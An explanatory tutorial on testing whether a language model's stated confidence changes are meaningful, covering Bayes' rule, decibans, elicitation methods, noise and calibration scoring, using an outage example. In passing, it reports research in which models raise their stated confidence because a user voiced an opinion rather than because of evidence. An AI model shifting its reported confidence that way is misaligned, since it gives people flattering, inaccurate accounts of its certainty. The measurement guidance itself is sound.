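# Stated confidence increases from language models: how to check whether the figures mean anything

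## What a stated increase in confidence claims

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask these models how certain they are as well as what they conclude. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase like "fairly sure", and it may change as the conversation adds new material. A model's stated confidence is the probability, percentage or wording it writes to express how certain it is about a claim. A stated update is the change in that stated confidence from before to after some evidence or reasoning.

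Suppose a web service goes down an hour after its engineers release a change to the code. One of them asks a model whether the change caused the outage, and the model writes 60%. She pastes in a log file (the server's running record of requests and errors) and asks again, and the model writes 80%. The increase from 60% to 80% means something much more exact than "more likely than before", and it is exact enough that someone could show it to be wrong.

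### Degrees of belief and the rule for changing them

The outage has already happened, and the change either caused it or did not, so the 60% is not a chance in the sense that one in six is the chance of rolling a six. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) calls chance in that sense physical probability and separates it from epistemic probability, which it divides into personal probability (somebody's own degree of belief) and logical probability. The outage figure is epistemic because it expresses how strongly to believe the claim given the available information. The probability before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so the 80% is the posterior for the log file and the prior for whatever the engineer pastes in next.

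Counting cases is the easiest way to see how a prior should turn into a posterior. Imagine 100 outages that all look like this one before anybody opens the log. If the prior of 60% is right, a code change caused 60 of them and something else caused the other 40. Suppose a log like the engineer's turns up in 48 of the 60 and in 12 of the 40. That makes 60 outages with such a log, and a code change caused 48 of them, so the posterior should be 80%.

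In this imagined population the log has a probability of 0.8 if the change was to blame and 0.3 if it was not. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 2.67. The arithmetic becomes simpler still with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence, and Bayes' rule takes this form:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

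Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A confidence of 60% is odds of 1.5 and a confidence of 80% is odds of 4, so the likelihood ratio for the log file has to be 4/1.5, or about 2.67.

Only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 matters to the stated update. Values of 0.08 and 0.03 would give the same answer, and any particular log file is very improbable whatever caused the outage. The model need not have computed any of this. But anyone who accepts its confidence figures from before and after the log, and accepts that the log was the only new information, must also accept that such a log is about 2.67 times as probable if the code change caused the outage as it is if something else did.

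"Something else" covers several possible causes, such as a failed disk, a surge of traffic or an expired security certificate, each weighted by its probability. A log full of timeouts might be strong evidence against an expired certificate but almost none against a surge. Turing (2015) discusses a similar problem with a cipher in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper typeset in 2015. He first calculates odds as though there were only two possibilities, then calls the argument "to some extent fallacious" for that reason, lists four further explanations and adds that there may always be theories nobody has suggested yet. Likewise, adding a rival cause that would produce the same log lowers the likelihood ratio for the outage.

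### Weight of evidence

Codebreakers had to multiply many likelihood ratios by hand, which was tedious. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Turing measured the result in decibans, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The evidence in his worked example is exactly as strong as the log file's. The example uses facts that Turing conceded were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, and two in three of those men die in their beds, compared with one in four men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in his bed then gives a factor of 8/3 in favour of heart failure, or 4.3 decibans.

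Evidence of 4.3 decibans doubles the probability of heart failure, from 20% to 40%. In the outage, the same amount of evidence raises the probability of the claim from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. A reader who judged evidence by the relative growth of the probability would wrongly conclude that the evidence from the deathbed was much stronger than the evidence from the log file.

I. J. Good worked with Turing on how to measure the weight of evidence at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good expressed the everyday idea of weighing evidence in numbers and used the word "plausibility" for the logarithm of the odds. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues that the weight a piece of evidence lends a claim should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the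 claim is false. The claim's probability after the evidence should depend only on that weight and the claim's probability beforehand. Together, these requirements mean that the weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add up, the weight has to be the logarithm of that ratio, and only the size of the unit is left to choose.

The log of the prior odds plus the weight of evidence equals the log of the posterior odds. For the outage, in decibans, that is 1.8 + 4.3 = 6.0 (the discrepancy is due to rounding). When there are two items of evidence, the weight of the second must be calculated given the first, so a second copy of the same log file adds nothing.

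Good estimated that one deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. One deciban raises a confidence of 60% to about 65%. The log file provides a little over four decibans of evidence, which is real but modest.

### Why "20% more confident" is not yet a figure

Suppose the model had written only that the log made it "20% more confident". From a start of 50%, this could mean a rise to 60% (a fifth more than 50), 70% (20 percentage points more) or 54.5% (odds multiplied by 1.2). These rises correspond to very different amounts of evidence (1.8, 3.7 and 0.8 decibans respectively). From a start of 90%, the first two readings are impossible because they give 108% and 110%.

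| Starting confidence | A fifth more | 20 points more | Odds × 1.2 | Odds × 2.67 (the log file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 30% | 11.8% | 22.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 64.3% | 80% |
| 90% | impossible | impossible | 91.5% | 96% |

The evidence is constant in the right-hand column. The same log file raises confidence by 23 percentage points for someone who starts at 50% and by 6 for someone who starts at 90%. Two people who agree completely about the log will therefore report different increases if they start at different confidence levels.

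Equal increases in stated confidence can also represent unequal amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Going from 89% to 99% is also a ten-point increase, but it takes a ratio of about 12, or 10.9 decibans, which is about six times the weight of evidence. The difference is easier to see in the chance of being wrong, which falls from 50 in 100 to 40 in 100 in the first case and from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100 in the second.

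Philosophers have proposed both the difference between posterior and prior and their ratio as measures of how far evidence supports a claim. I. J. Good objected to the difference by comparing three increases of 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but no finite likelihood ratio raises it from 0.75 to 1, and an increase from 0.9 would give 1.15, which is not a probability. He thought that much the same objection ruled out the ratio of posterior to prior.

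### What to fix before checking

A stated update becomes checkable once the reader has pinned down five things.

- The exact claim. "The change caused the outage" may mean that the change was the only cause, that the outage would not have happened without it, or just that it made a bad situation worse. If the model's 60% is about one of these and its 80% about another, there is no update to check.
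- What would settle it. The engineers could agree to withdraw the change, replay the same traffic and see whether the service fails again, or to accept the finding of an incident review. They need to agree on this before they know how it comes out.
- The starting figure, together with the information behind it. Good notes that the initial probability of a defendant's guilt is far smaller for a random person in the world than for a resident of the village where the crime took place. Likewise, 60% for an outage that began an hour after a release is a different prior from 60% for an outage at an unknown time.
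- The evidence. The engineer pasted in a log. If she also wrote "I have a bad feeling about that release", then two things came between the figures, and the ratio of 2.67 belongs to both together.
- The unit: percentage points, a relative change, or odds.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a biology benchmark that does all this in advance. Every claim follows a template, for example that a given drug raises or lowers the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. A numerical rule applied to a real experiment, which the model never sees, determines whether the claim counts as supported. The model gives a probability before seeing any evidence, then a new one after each of up to 16 results from related experiments. The paper expresses each change in decibans. An engineer investigating one outage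 can't match this, but she can write down the claim and the test before she opens the log.

Even in that orderly setting, the written figures were coarse. Igoe and colleagues collected 13,056 of them from each model and found that models writing their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. This coarseness matters much more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. A written 99% could be rounded from anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, a range of 4.8 decibans, which is more than all the evidence from the log file.

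### Coherence, outcomes and dependence on the evidence

The 80% could be a good figure in three separate ways. It could be consistent with the other probabilities the model gives, it could match what happens in the world, and it could depend on the log, meaning that a different log would have produced a different figure. People tend to confuse these because a careful reasoner would manage all three at once.

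Coherence is agreement among a set of probabilities under the rules of probability. To test it, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They then compare the posterior these answers imply with the one the model gives. If the engineer does this, the model might give a 50% probability of seeing such a log if the change caused the outage and 40% if it did not. The ratio of 1.25 would raise the prior from 60% to only about 65%. The stated 80% would then be about 15 points higher than the model's other answers imply, which the engineer can establish without knowing what caused the outage.

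Checking coherence doesn't require knowing the truth, so it can't show whether an update is justified. Suppose the model had answered 80% and 30% instead, making its figures consistent, but logs of this kind actually turn up equally often in both sorts of outage. The update would be coherent but unjustified, and the figure should have stayed at 60%.

Checking a stated probability against outcomes takes many cases, because 80% is compatible with either result in a single outage. Over many cases, about 80% of the claims given 80% should prove true, a property called calibration. But a model can be calibrated without reading the evidence. For example, engineers might paste in a log mostly when they already have good reason to suspect the release, and the release might be to blame in 80% of those cases. A model that wrote 80% whenever a log appeared, regardless of its contents, would then be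 perfectly calibrated, only because of when engineers choose to include logs. Igoe and colleagues note of their own data that the stated probabilities alone do not show whether a model used the evidence or relied on its prior about the hypothesis.

A tester can therefore check whether the increase depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. A tester can give the model a log from a quiet day, or one in which the errors began before the release. If the model still states 80%, the original log was not the reason for the increase, however convincing the model's explanation is. This test doesn't show whether the increase is the right size. A model that jumps to 99% when it sees the log and drops back when the log is removed would pass, even though it badly overstates the strength of the evidence.

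One error can offset another. Atwell and colleagues describe models that move too little on the evidence and then move further when the user voices an opinion, which brings the final figure closer to the coherent one. In the outage example, a model's own answers might imply 80%, but it writes 70% after seeing the log and reaches 80% only when the engineer adds that she thinks the release was the cause. The researchers call this right for the wrong reason. An engineer who checked only coherence would be pleased with the result, but the next time her hunch was wrong, the same tendency would move the figure in the wrong direction.

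### Whether there is a belief behind the figure

It is disputed whether the model has degrees of belief that 60% and 80% could represent. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they attribute one to a model.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it literally. "Confidence" can't be shorthand for the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, and not only in claims about which word follows which. Nor is it just a label for useful numbers that engineers can extract. Many of the same researchers say they want models to be honest about their uncertainty, and they worry that a model could produce well-calibrated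 percentages simply by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the percentages are supposed to reflect confidence that the model itself has.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that a model has actual levels of confidence behind the figures it states. A model's reports of its own confidence are weak evidence, since training teaches it to reproduce human talk, including talk about confidence. Studies of models' internal activity are more promising. A small auxiliary network can use that activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence the model is processing is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model attaches a degree of confidence to each proposition. Keeling and Street point out that a set of desires that happened to correlate with the truth would pass the same test.

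They add a measurement problem that would remain even if models did have credences. A written percentage is a random sample from the several percentages the model might have written. Internal probabilities avoid this randomness, but they are probabilities of words rather than degrees of belief in propositions. If "Yes" gets 70% and "probably" gets 12%, no obvious rule combines the two into one degree of belief. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use internal probabilities to measure updating in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, and concede that it is unclear whether these are an accurate proxy for the beliefs that would guide action.

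Atwell and colleagues define a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked. They treat these as "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about inner states. If the figure rises from 70% to 95% because the user expressed an opinion, with no new evidence, the output is faulty. They argue that a model whose stated probabilities break the rules of probability can't support decisions well, even if its internal states are consistent.

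Newer evidence narrows the gap between these positions somewhat. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number per case, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tried to predict the remaining answers from it.

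This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put a pair of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single written probability did over 90% as well as a number inferred from all the other answers. Weak models were much less predictable. They also used a different threshold for acting depending on whether the prompt described a choice in terms of bets or costs, even when the payoffs were equivalent.

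This is evidence against the worst possibility Keeling and Street leave open, that a written percentage has no steady connection with anything else in the model. It doesn't address their question about inner states, and Smolin and Wilder themselves say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that any model believes anything. The results also don't show that the figures are right, because the figures predicted what a model would answer, and a model can be consistently mistaken.

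The engineer can check most of what matters to her under either verdict. She can compare the model's figures with one another, compare them with the causes that later reviews establish, and swap the log to see which figures change. These checks need only text and events, but they can't show whether the model is honestly reporting what it thinks. If an imitation of a well-calibrated expert is right 80% of the time when it writes 80%, it is still as useful as a sincere report for deciding whether to withdraw the release.

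The question of whose belief it is affects how to read the 60% and the 80%. Smolin and Wilder had two models of different capability each write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. Roughly half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning the model had written beforehand, even though the evidence was identical throughout. If the engineer gets her 60% in one conversation and her 80% in another, some of the 20-point increase may come from differences in the reasoning between the two conversations, and the log file may have contributed less than 4.3 decibans.

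## Obtaining the before and after figures

To measure how the log file changed the model's confidence, the engineer needs two figures that differ only because of the log. She asks the model the same question about one claim in two fresh conversations. Both describe the outage in the same words, but only one includes the log. She repeats each conversation several times, averages the answers and subtracts the average without the log from the average with it. If she converts both averages to log odds before subtracting, the difference is the implied weight of evidence.

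The question has to name the claim. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks models, in a separate call, for a whole number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". That wording suits a quiz, but it is risky for measuring an update because the model's answer may change. If the model first says "the release" at 60% and later "a failed disk" at 80%, its confidence in the release has dropped to 20% or less. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) avoids the problem by describing a situation, giving a statement and asking how likely the statement is to be true. The model must end with a line containing a percentage, decimals allowed, which a program can extract.

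### Five ways to get a probability

A written percentage is only one of the options, and they measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | The figure the model writes when asked | Text only | Round numbers, ceilings, sensitivity to wording |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours one continuation, such as "a" over "b" | Access to internal probabilities, plus questions with known answers to correct them | Order and labels of the options; copied text looks certain |
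| Frequency over repeated samples | How often the model gives the same answer | Many calls with random sampling | Unanimous errors; results near 0% or 100% |
| Several weighted estimates | The centre and spread of one written list | Text only, with longer answers | Can weaken the response to evidence |
| A second model reading the text | How confident the text seems to that model | The text and a second model | Adds the second model's mistakes |

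Asking a model to write down its confidence as a number takes the least compute, and with capable models the number is surprisingly informative. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. When a correct and a wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher written confidence about 95% of the time, though this result rests on fewer than ten errors per model. Small models can be far worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) ran a similar test on Gemma 3 4B and found that 97.7% of the written figures were at the top of the scale. The ranking was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

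The wording of the question also affects the figures. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The figures moved by 4 to 8 points on average. An engineer who words her question differently before and after the log could therefore cause much of a 10-point change herself.

Token probabilities avoid the written scale but have their own scale problem. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city and read off the probabilities of "a" and "b" as the next token. They had to divide Gemma 3 12B's raw scores by 3.3 to bring these probabilities into line with how often it was right. With two options, that turns a raw 99% into 80%. It also shrinks every update,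 measured in log odds, to less than a third of its raw size, so the size of an uncorrected update means very little.

The layout of the question can also shift these probabilities. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) offered models two equally probable outcomes and found that they generally favoured whichever the prompt mentioned first. Swapping the order and averaging the results helps reduce this bias. It is harder to correct for a model copying an estimate it has already written. In one of Jhang's side experiments, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to draft its estimates in prose and then copy them into the required format in about three-quarters of its answers. Once "80%" is in the text, the model can assign a very high probability to writing "80%" again, even if it is unsure about the outage.

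Researchers haven't settled whether written confidence or token probabilities are the better source when both are available. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found written confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues in which written confidence sometimes did better. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so written confidence is often the only option.

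Confidence can be estimated by asking a model the same question ten times, such as "Did the change cause the outage, yes or no?", and counting the answers, but the count can overstate confidence. A model that is 60% sure the answer is yes and always picks the likelier side will say yes all ten times. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and on 84.6% of them the model was right either every time or never. The number of correct answers per question separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but counting correct answers requires an answer key. Someone without a key can count only how often the answers agree. Meyer and colleagues measured agreement using three extra answers per question and found it a weaker signal than the model's written confidence figure. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's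 eight.

The fourth method is to ask the model for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and take the weighted average. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which the model estimates the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, the model wrote 2%. Asked for five estimates, it wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which give a weighted average of 1.925%. The model could see its earlier estimates when it wrote each later one, so the five aren't independent.

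On problems where Bayes' rule fixes the right answer, Jhang found that asking a model for five estimates with weights raised its average error by 2.75 points compared with asking for the five estimates alone. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from the request itself. When the model wrote a short calculation and then gave a single number, its error was close to the lowest possible.

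Finally, a second model can read the first model's reasoning and estimate a probability from it. The Martingale Score, a test that needs no known outcomes, gets its figures this way. This method is useful when nobody asked the first model for a probability at the time, but the second model's readings need checking. Meyer and colleagues used a model for a different reading task, comparing biographical claims with Wikipedia articles, and had to correct its labels for 15 of the 20 claims it had marked as contradicted.

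For the outage, repeated written numbers are the sensible default. Whichever method the engineer chooses, she should use it for both figures.

### Asking for the prior without the evidence

Suppose the model reads the log and then writes, "This raised my confidence from 60% to 80%." It produced both figures with the log in view. A prior of 50% would have implied a likelihood ratio of 4, and a prior of 70% would have implied a ratio of 1.7. Both are believable strengths for a log file. Any prior strictly between 0% and 100% is consistent with a posterior of 80%, given a suitable likelihood ratio. A prior reconstructed afterwards can therefore give the log whatever strength suits the explanation without violating Bayes' rule.

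People similarly overestimate the probability they would have given an event once they learn how it turned out, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Jhang describes a way to measure the equivalent in models. In one call, the model estimates the probability of an outcome without being told what happened. In another, it is told the outcome, then asked to set it aside and make a prediction from the situation alone. The gap between the two answers shows how much knowing the outcome affected the reconstruction. The engineer can do the same with her log. If the model gives 60% in a fresh conversation, and 70% in a conversation containing the log when she asks it to ignore the log, the reconstructed prior is off by 10 points.

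Unlike a person who has read the log, a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of it, so the engineer can still obtain a clean prior after everyone on her team has read it. She can ask at any time, provided the log is not in the text. This works for a private outage, but the model may have learned the outcome of a public event during training, and a fresh conversation won't remove that knowledge.

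She should also decide which evidence to show before she reads it. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared two ways for GPT-5.5 to choose facts from medical cases. When the model requested facts without knowing what they would reveal, it reached the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases after three requests. When it picked three facts after seeing the completed case, though not the official diagnosis, it did so in 73.5%. Some requests had returned nothing new, but a gap of about 30 points remained when the number of facts was equal. An engineer who reads the whole log and pastes in the ten most telling lines is measuring the effect of her selection as well as that of the log.

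### One conversation or two

Most people ask for both figures in a single conversation, where the model can see its first answer when it writes the second. Kumaran and colleagues tested how seeing the first answer affects the second. They asked a model about a city's latitude, showed it advice supposedly from another model, and then asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the transcript included the model's first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even when the advice contained no information. These are older models, and the confidence came from token probabilities, so the size of the effect may differ in a current model writing percentages.

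If the first answer in the outage conversation was "probably the release", some of the rise to 80% could come from the model having its own earlier answer in the context. Using two separate conversations removes that influence, but it also adds the noise that Smolin and Wilder measured, because the model may reason differently in each. It also measures something slightly different. Jhang concedes that two separate calls give the difference between answers to two inputs, and that no single process of reasoning has revised its view.

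Separate conversations are better for measuring the effect of the log, and repeating them reduces the noise. If the engineer wants to judge a statement from an actual chat, she should keep the single conversation and add a control in which she asks twice with only an irrelevant message in between. If confidence rises by 8 points in the control and by 20 in the real conversation, the log accounts for about 12 points. Where the software allows it, she can also keep the conversation but blank out the first answer, as Kumaran's team did.

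### How far one sentence moves a model

*Hearsay or Fact?* applies the two-conversation procedure on a large scale. It uses an existing collection of short scenes, each with a statement that might be true of it. For each statement, people had written one sentence that makes it more likely and another that makes it less likely. Jhang asked for the statement's probability with no extra sentence, with the strengthening sentence and with the weakening one, each in a separate call. The test covered 13 models in 15 configurations, where a configuration is a model together with the settings and software used to run it. Two configurations received 240 scenes and the rest received 120.

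The main measure is the average movement in the expected direction. Write $p_0$ for the prior, $p_S$ for the probability after the strengthening sentence and $p_W$ for the probability after the weakening one:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_S - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_S - p_W)$$

The prior cancels out, so a bad prior can't distort the average, but this also means that $s$ actually compares two posteriors.

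On average, all 15 configurations moved in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 points. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol rose by 25.9 points after strengthening sentences and fell by 24.7 after weakening ones. Individual answers were less consistent. gpt-6.1-sol moved in the expected direction 83% of the time, moved in the wrong direction 9% of the time, and otherwise repeated its earlier figure. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the rates were 55% expected and 16% wrong. Some wrong moves are probably noise, since 45 to 77% of them, depending on the configuration, were 10 points or less. A few may be due to errors in the material, because reviewers of the original collection had judged about 9% of its weakening sentences to be strengthening.

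Jhang then changed only the introduction to the sentence, from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". Movement was smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2 to 9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the drop was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B, which showed none. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but that alone should shrink a movement without reversing it. Reversals became more common in the seven configurations where the paper compares the rates. In one scene with two college football players, a Gemma model started at 80%. It fell to 0% when told it had "learned" that the players were ten years old, but rose to 100% when told that someone said so, as if the absurd report were evidence for the statement. The comparison uses only one phrase for hearsay, and "something you learned" implies that the sentence is true.

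The last comparison was between a single number and five weighted estimates. Using five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or lower, or 95% or higher) in all 15 configurations. The share fell from 25% to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2. But OLMo-2's average movement also fell, from 20 points to about 6, so it had become less extreme largely by responding less to the evidence. Average movement fell by 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol and showed no measurable drop for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

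The result even depends on how the engineer summarizes the five estimates. With gpt-oss-120b, the plain average moved 5.9 points less than the single number, the weighted average 2.3 points less, and the estimate with the highest weight 1.7 points more. A report of a 20-point update is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain it.

According to Jhang, the main limit is that the collection records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't show whether a move of 16 points is too small or one of 29 too large. A model that moved 25 points in the right direction on every sentence, weak or strong, would score very well.

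### Round numbers and ceilings

The coarse figures that Igoe and colleagues found in biology also appear on other questions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

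If a model writes 90 or 95 and nothing between, its figures hide small updates and exaggerate others. The step from 90 to 95 is 3.2 decibans, not much less than the log file's 4.3. Evidence worth 1 deciban will therefore either leave the figure unchanged or appear to be worth three times as much. An unchanged figure is thus weak evidence that the model ignored the log.

If the model gives 100% before seeing the log, its figure cannot rise, however strongly the log supports the claim. Under Bayes' rule, 100% means infinite odds, which no finite evidence could lower either, so a model that drops to 90% on seeing contrary evidence must have rounded its first figure or given it carelessly. If the figure stays at 100%, the engineer should record the update as unmeasurable, because recording it as zero would wrongly suggest that the log made no difference. She can ask again and allow decimals,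 or test the model with evidence against the claim, since its figure can still fall.

Changing the scale is less certain to help. Dai and Wang found that on a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, though only slightly for GPT-5.2. But each step on that scale is five percentage points, which is too coarse to show a small update. In Jhang's tests on problems with a known posterior, smaller scales increased the error. A scale from 0 to 100 with decimals is safer for measuring changes.

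### Testing a 10-point change against the noise

Suppose the engineer asks each question ten times, in fresh conversations, and gets these invented answers:

| | Answers (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the log | 55, 60, 60, 65, 60, 70, 60, 55, 65, 60 | 61 | 4.6 |
| With the log | 60, 75, 70, 80, 70, 75, 65, 80, 70, 65 | 71 | 6.6 |

The standard deviation measures how widely single answers scatter around their average. The averages differ by 10 points, and the uncertainty in that difference, its standard error, is:

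$$\sqrt{\frac{4.6^2}{10} + \frac{6.6^2}{10}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The change is about four times its standard error, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points, so noise alone is a poor explanation. The evidence is still modest, since going from 61% to 71% takes about 2 decibans of evidence.

If she had asked only once each way, the same 10-point gap would have been weak evidence that the log had an effect. With this much scatter, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 8 points, so a gap of 10 or more would occur about one time in five even if the log had no effect. Ten answers each way would be too few to detect a real change of 3 points, which would take about thirty each way.

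Models differ a great deal in how much their answers vary when a prompt is repeated. When Jhang gave the models identical prompts a second time, the answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol and 9.6 for the small Qwen3-8B. A 10-point change between two single answers from Qwen3-8B is about what one would expect with no evidence.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure how much the figures vary with the wording of the question. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that some models returned identical output in all 40 of its repeats, and warns that this does not establish reliability across different versions of a question. For such a model the standard deviation is zero, so any change would count as real under the calculation above. A better method is for the engineer to write ten wordings of the question, ask each with and without the log, and calculate the difference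 between the two figures for each wording. The engineer then compares the average of the ten differences with its standard error (their standard deviation divided by the square root of ten). Subtracting within each wording removes any effect that the wording has equally on both figures.

### Checklist

- Write down the exact claim and the question, and use the same words before and after.
- Choose the evidence before reading it.
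- Get the prior from a conversation that doesn't contain the evidence, and disregard any prior the model supplies afterwards.
- Use the same method for both figures, and report which one it was.
- Ask at least ten times each way, in several wordings, and keep every answer.
- Treat 0% and 100% as readings off the end of the scale.
- Count a change as real only if it is more than about twice its standard error.
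- If both figures come from one conversation, run it again with an irrelevant message in place of the evidence and subtract that change.

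## Testing confidence levels against outcomes

Asking the question many times gives the engineer a steady 80%, but a steady figure can still be wrong. To find out whether causes to which this model gives an 80% probability turn out to be correct about 80% of the time, she needs many outages for which the model gave a probability and somebody later established the cause.

Suppose her company has records of 200 outages. For each one, she gives the model the description and log as they stood at the time, asks how likely it is that the latest release caused the outage, and compares the answer with the incident review. The reviewers must determine the cause without seeing the model's figure, because it could sway them. She also has to include every outage, because reviewing only those where the model's answer seemed odd would make the model look worse than it is.

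### Drawing a reliability diagram

These are invented results:

| Stated probability | Outages | Caused by the release | Observed share | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 25% | −5 points |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | +10 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | +20 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | +10 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share (up the side) against the stated probability (along the bottom), with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The engineer's five points start just above the diagonal at 20%, touch it at 40%, fall furthest below it at 80%, where the observed share was 60%, and come part of the way back at 90%.

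The points also rise from left to right, so releases with higher figures were more often to blame. If the points were flat, the figures would have been no help in deciding which releases to suspect. If the model had used dozens of different values, she would have had to group them into bins, such as 70% to 79%, and plot one point for each bin's average.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between stated and observed, ignoring the sign and weighting each bin by its number of cases. With $n_k$ of the $N$ cases in bin $k$, an average stated probability $p_k$ and an observed share $o_k$:

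$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k - o_k \rvert$$

This comes to 9.5 points for the 200 outages. If she keeps the signs, the average is 7.5 points of overconfidence, because the 20% row shows underconfidence.

The ECE depends on the bins. If the engineer uses only two, one for figures up to 60% and one for everything above, the ECE of the same answers drops from 9.5 to 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Two published ECEs are therefore comparable only if the researchers binned the same way.

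### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. An 80% costs 0.04 if the release was to blame and 0.64 if it was not. The engineer's model scores 0.2335.

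The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Suppose it holds that the claim has probability $q$ but reports $p$. Its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and since the last term doesn't depend on $p$, the score is lowest when $p = q$.

Some sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's loss is the absolute difference between its stated probability $p$ and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster that is 60% confident would then expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% but only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

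### Splitting the Brier score

A single Brier score mixes up how well the model knows its own reliability with how well it tells guilty releases from innocent ones. When all cases in a group share the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three terms, where $b$ is the base rate, the share of all claims that were true:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-b)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

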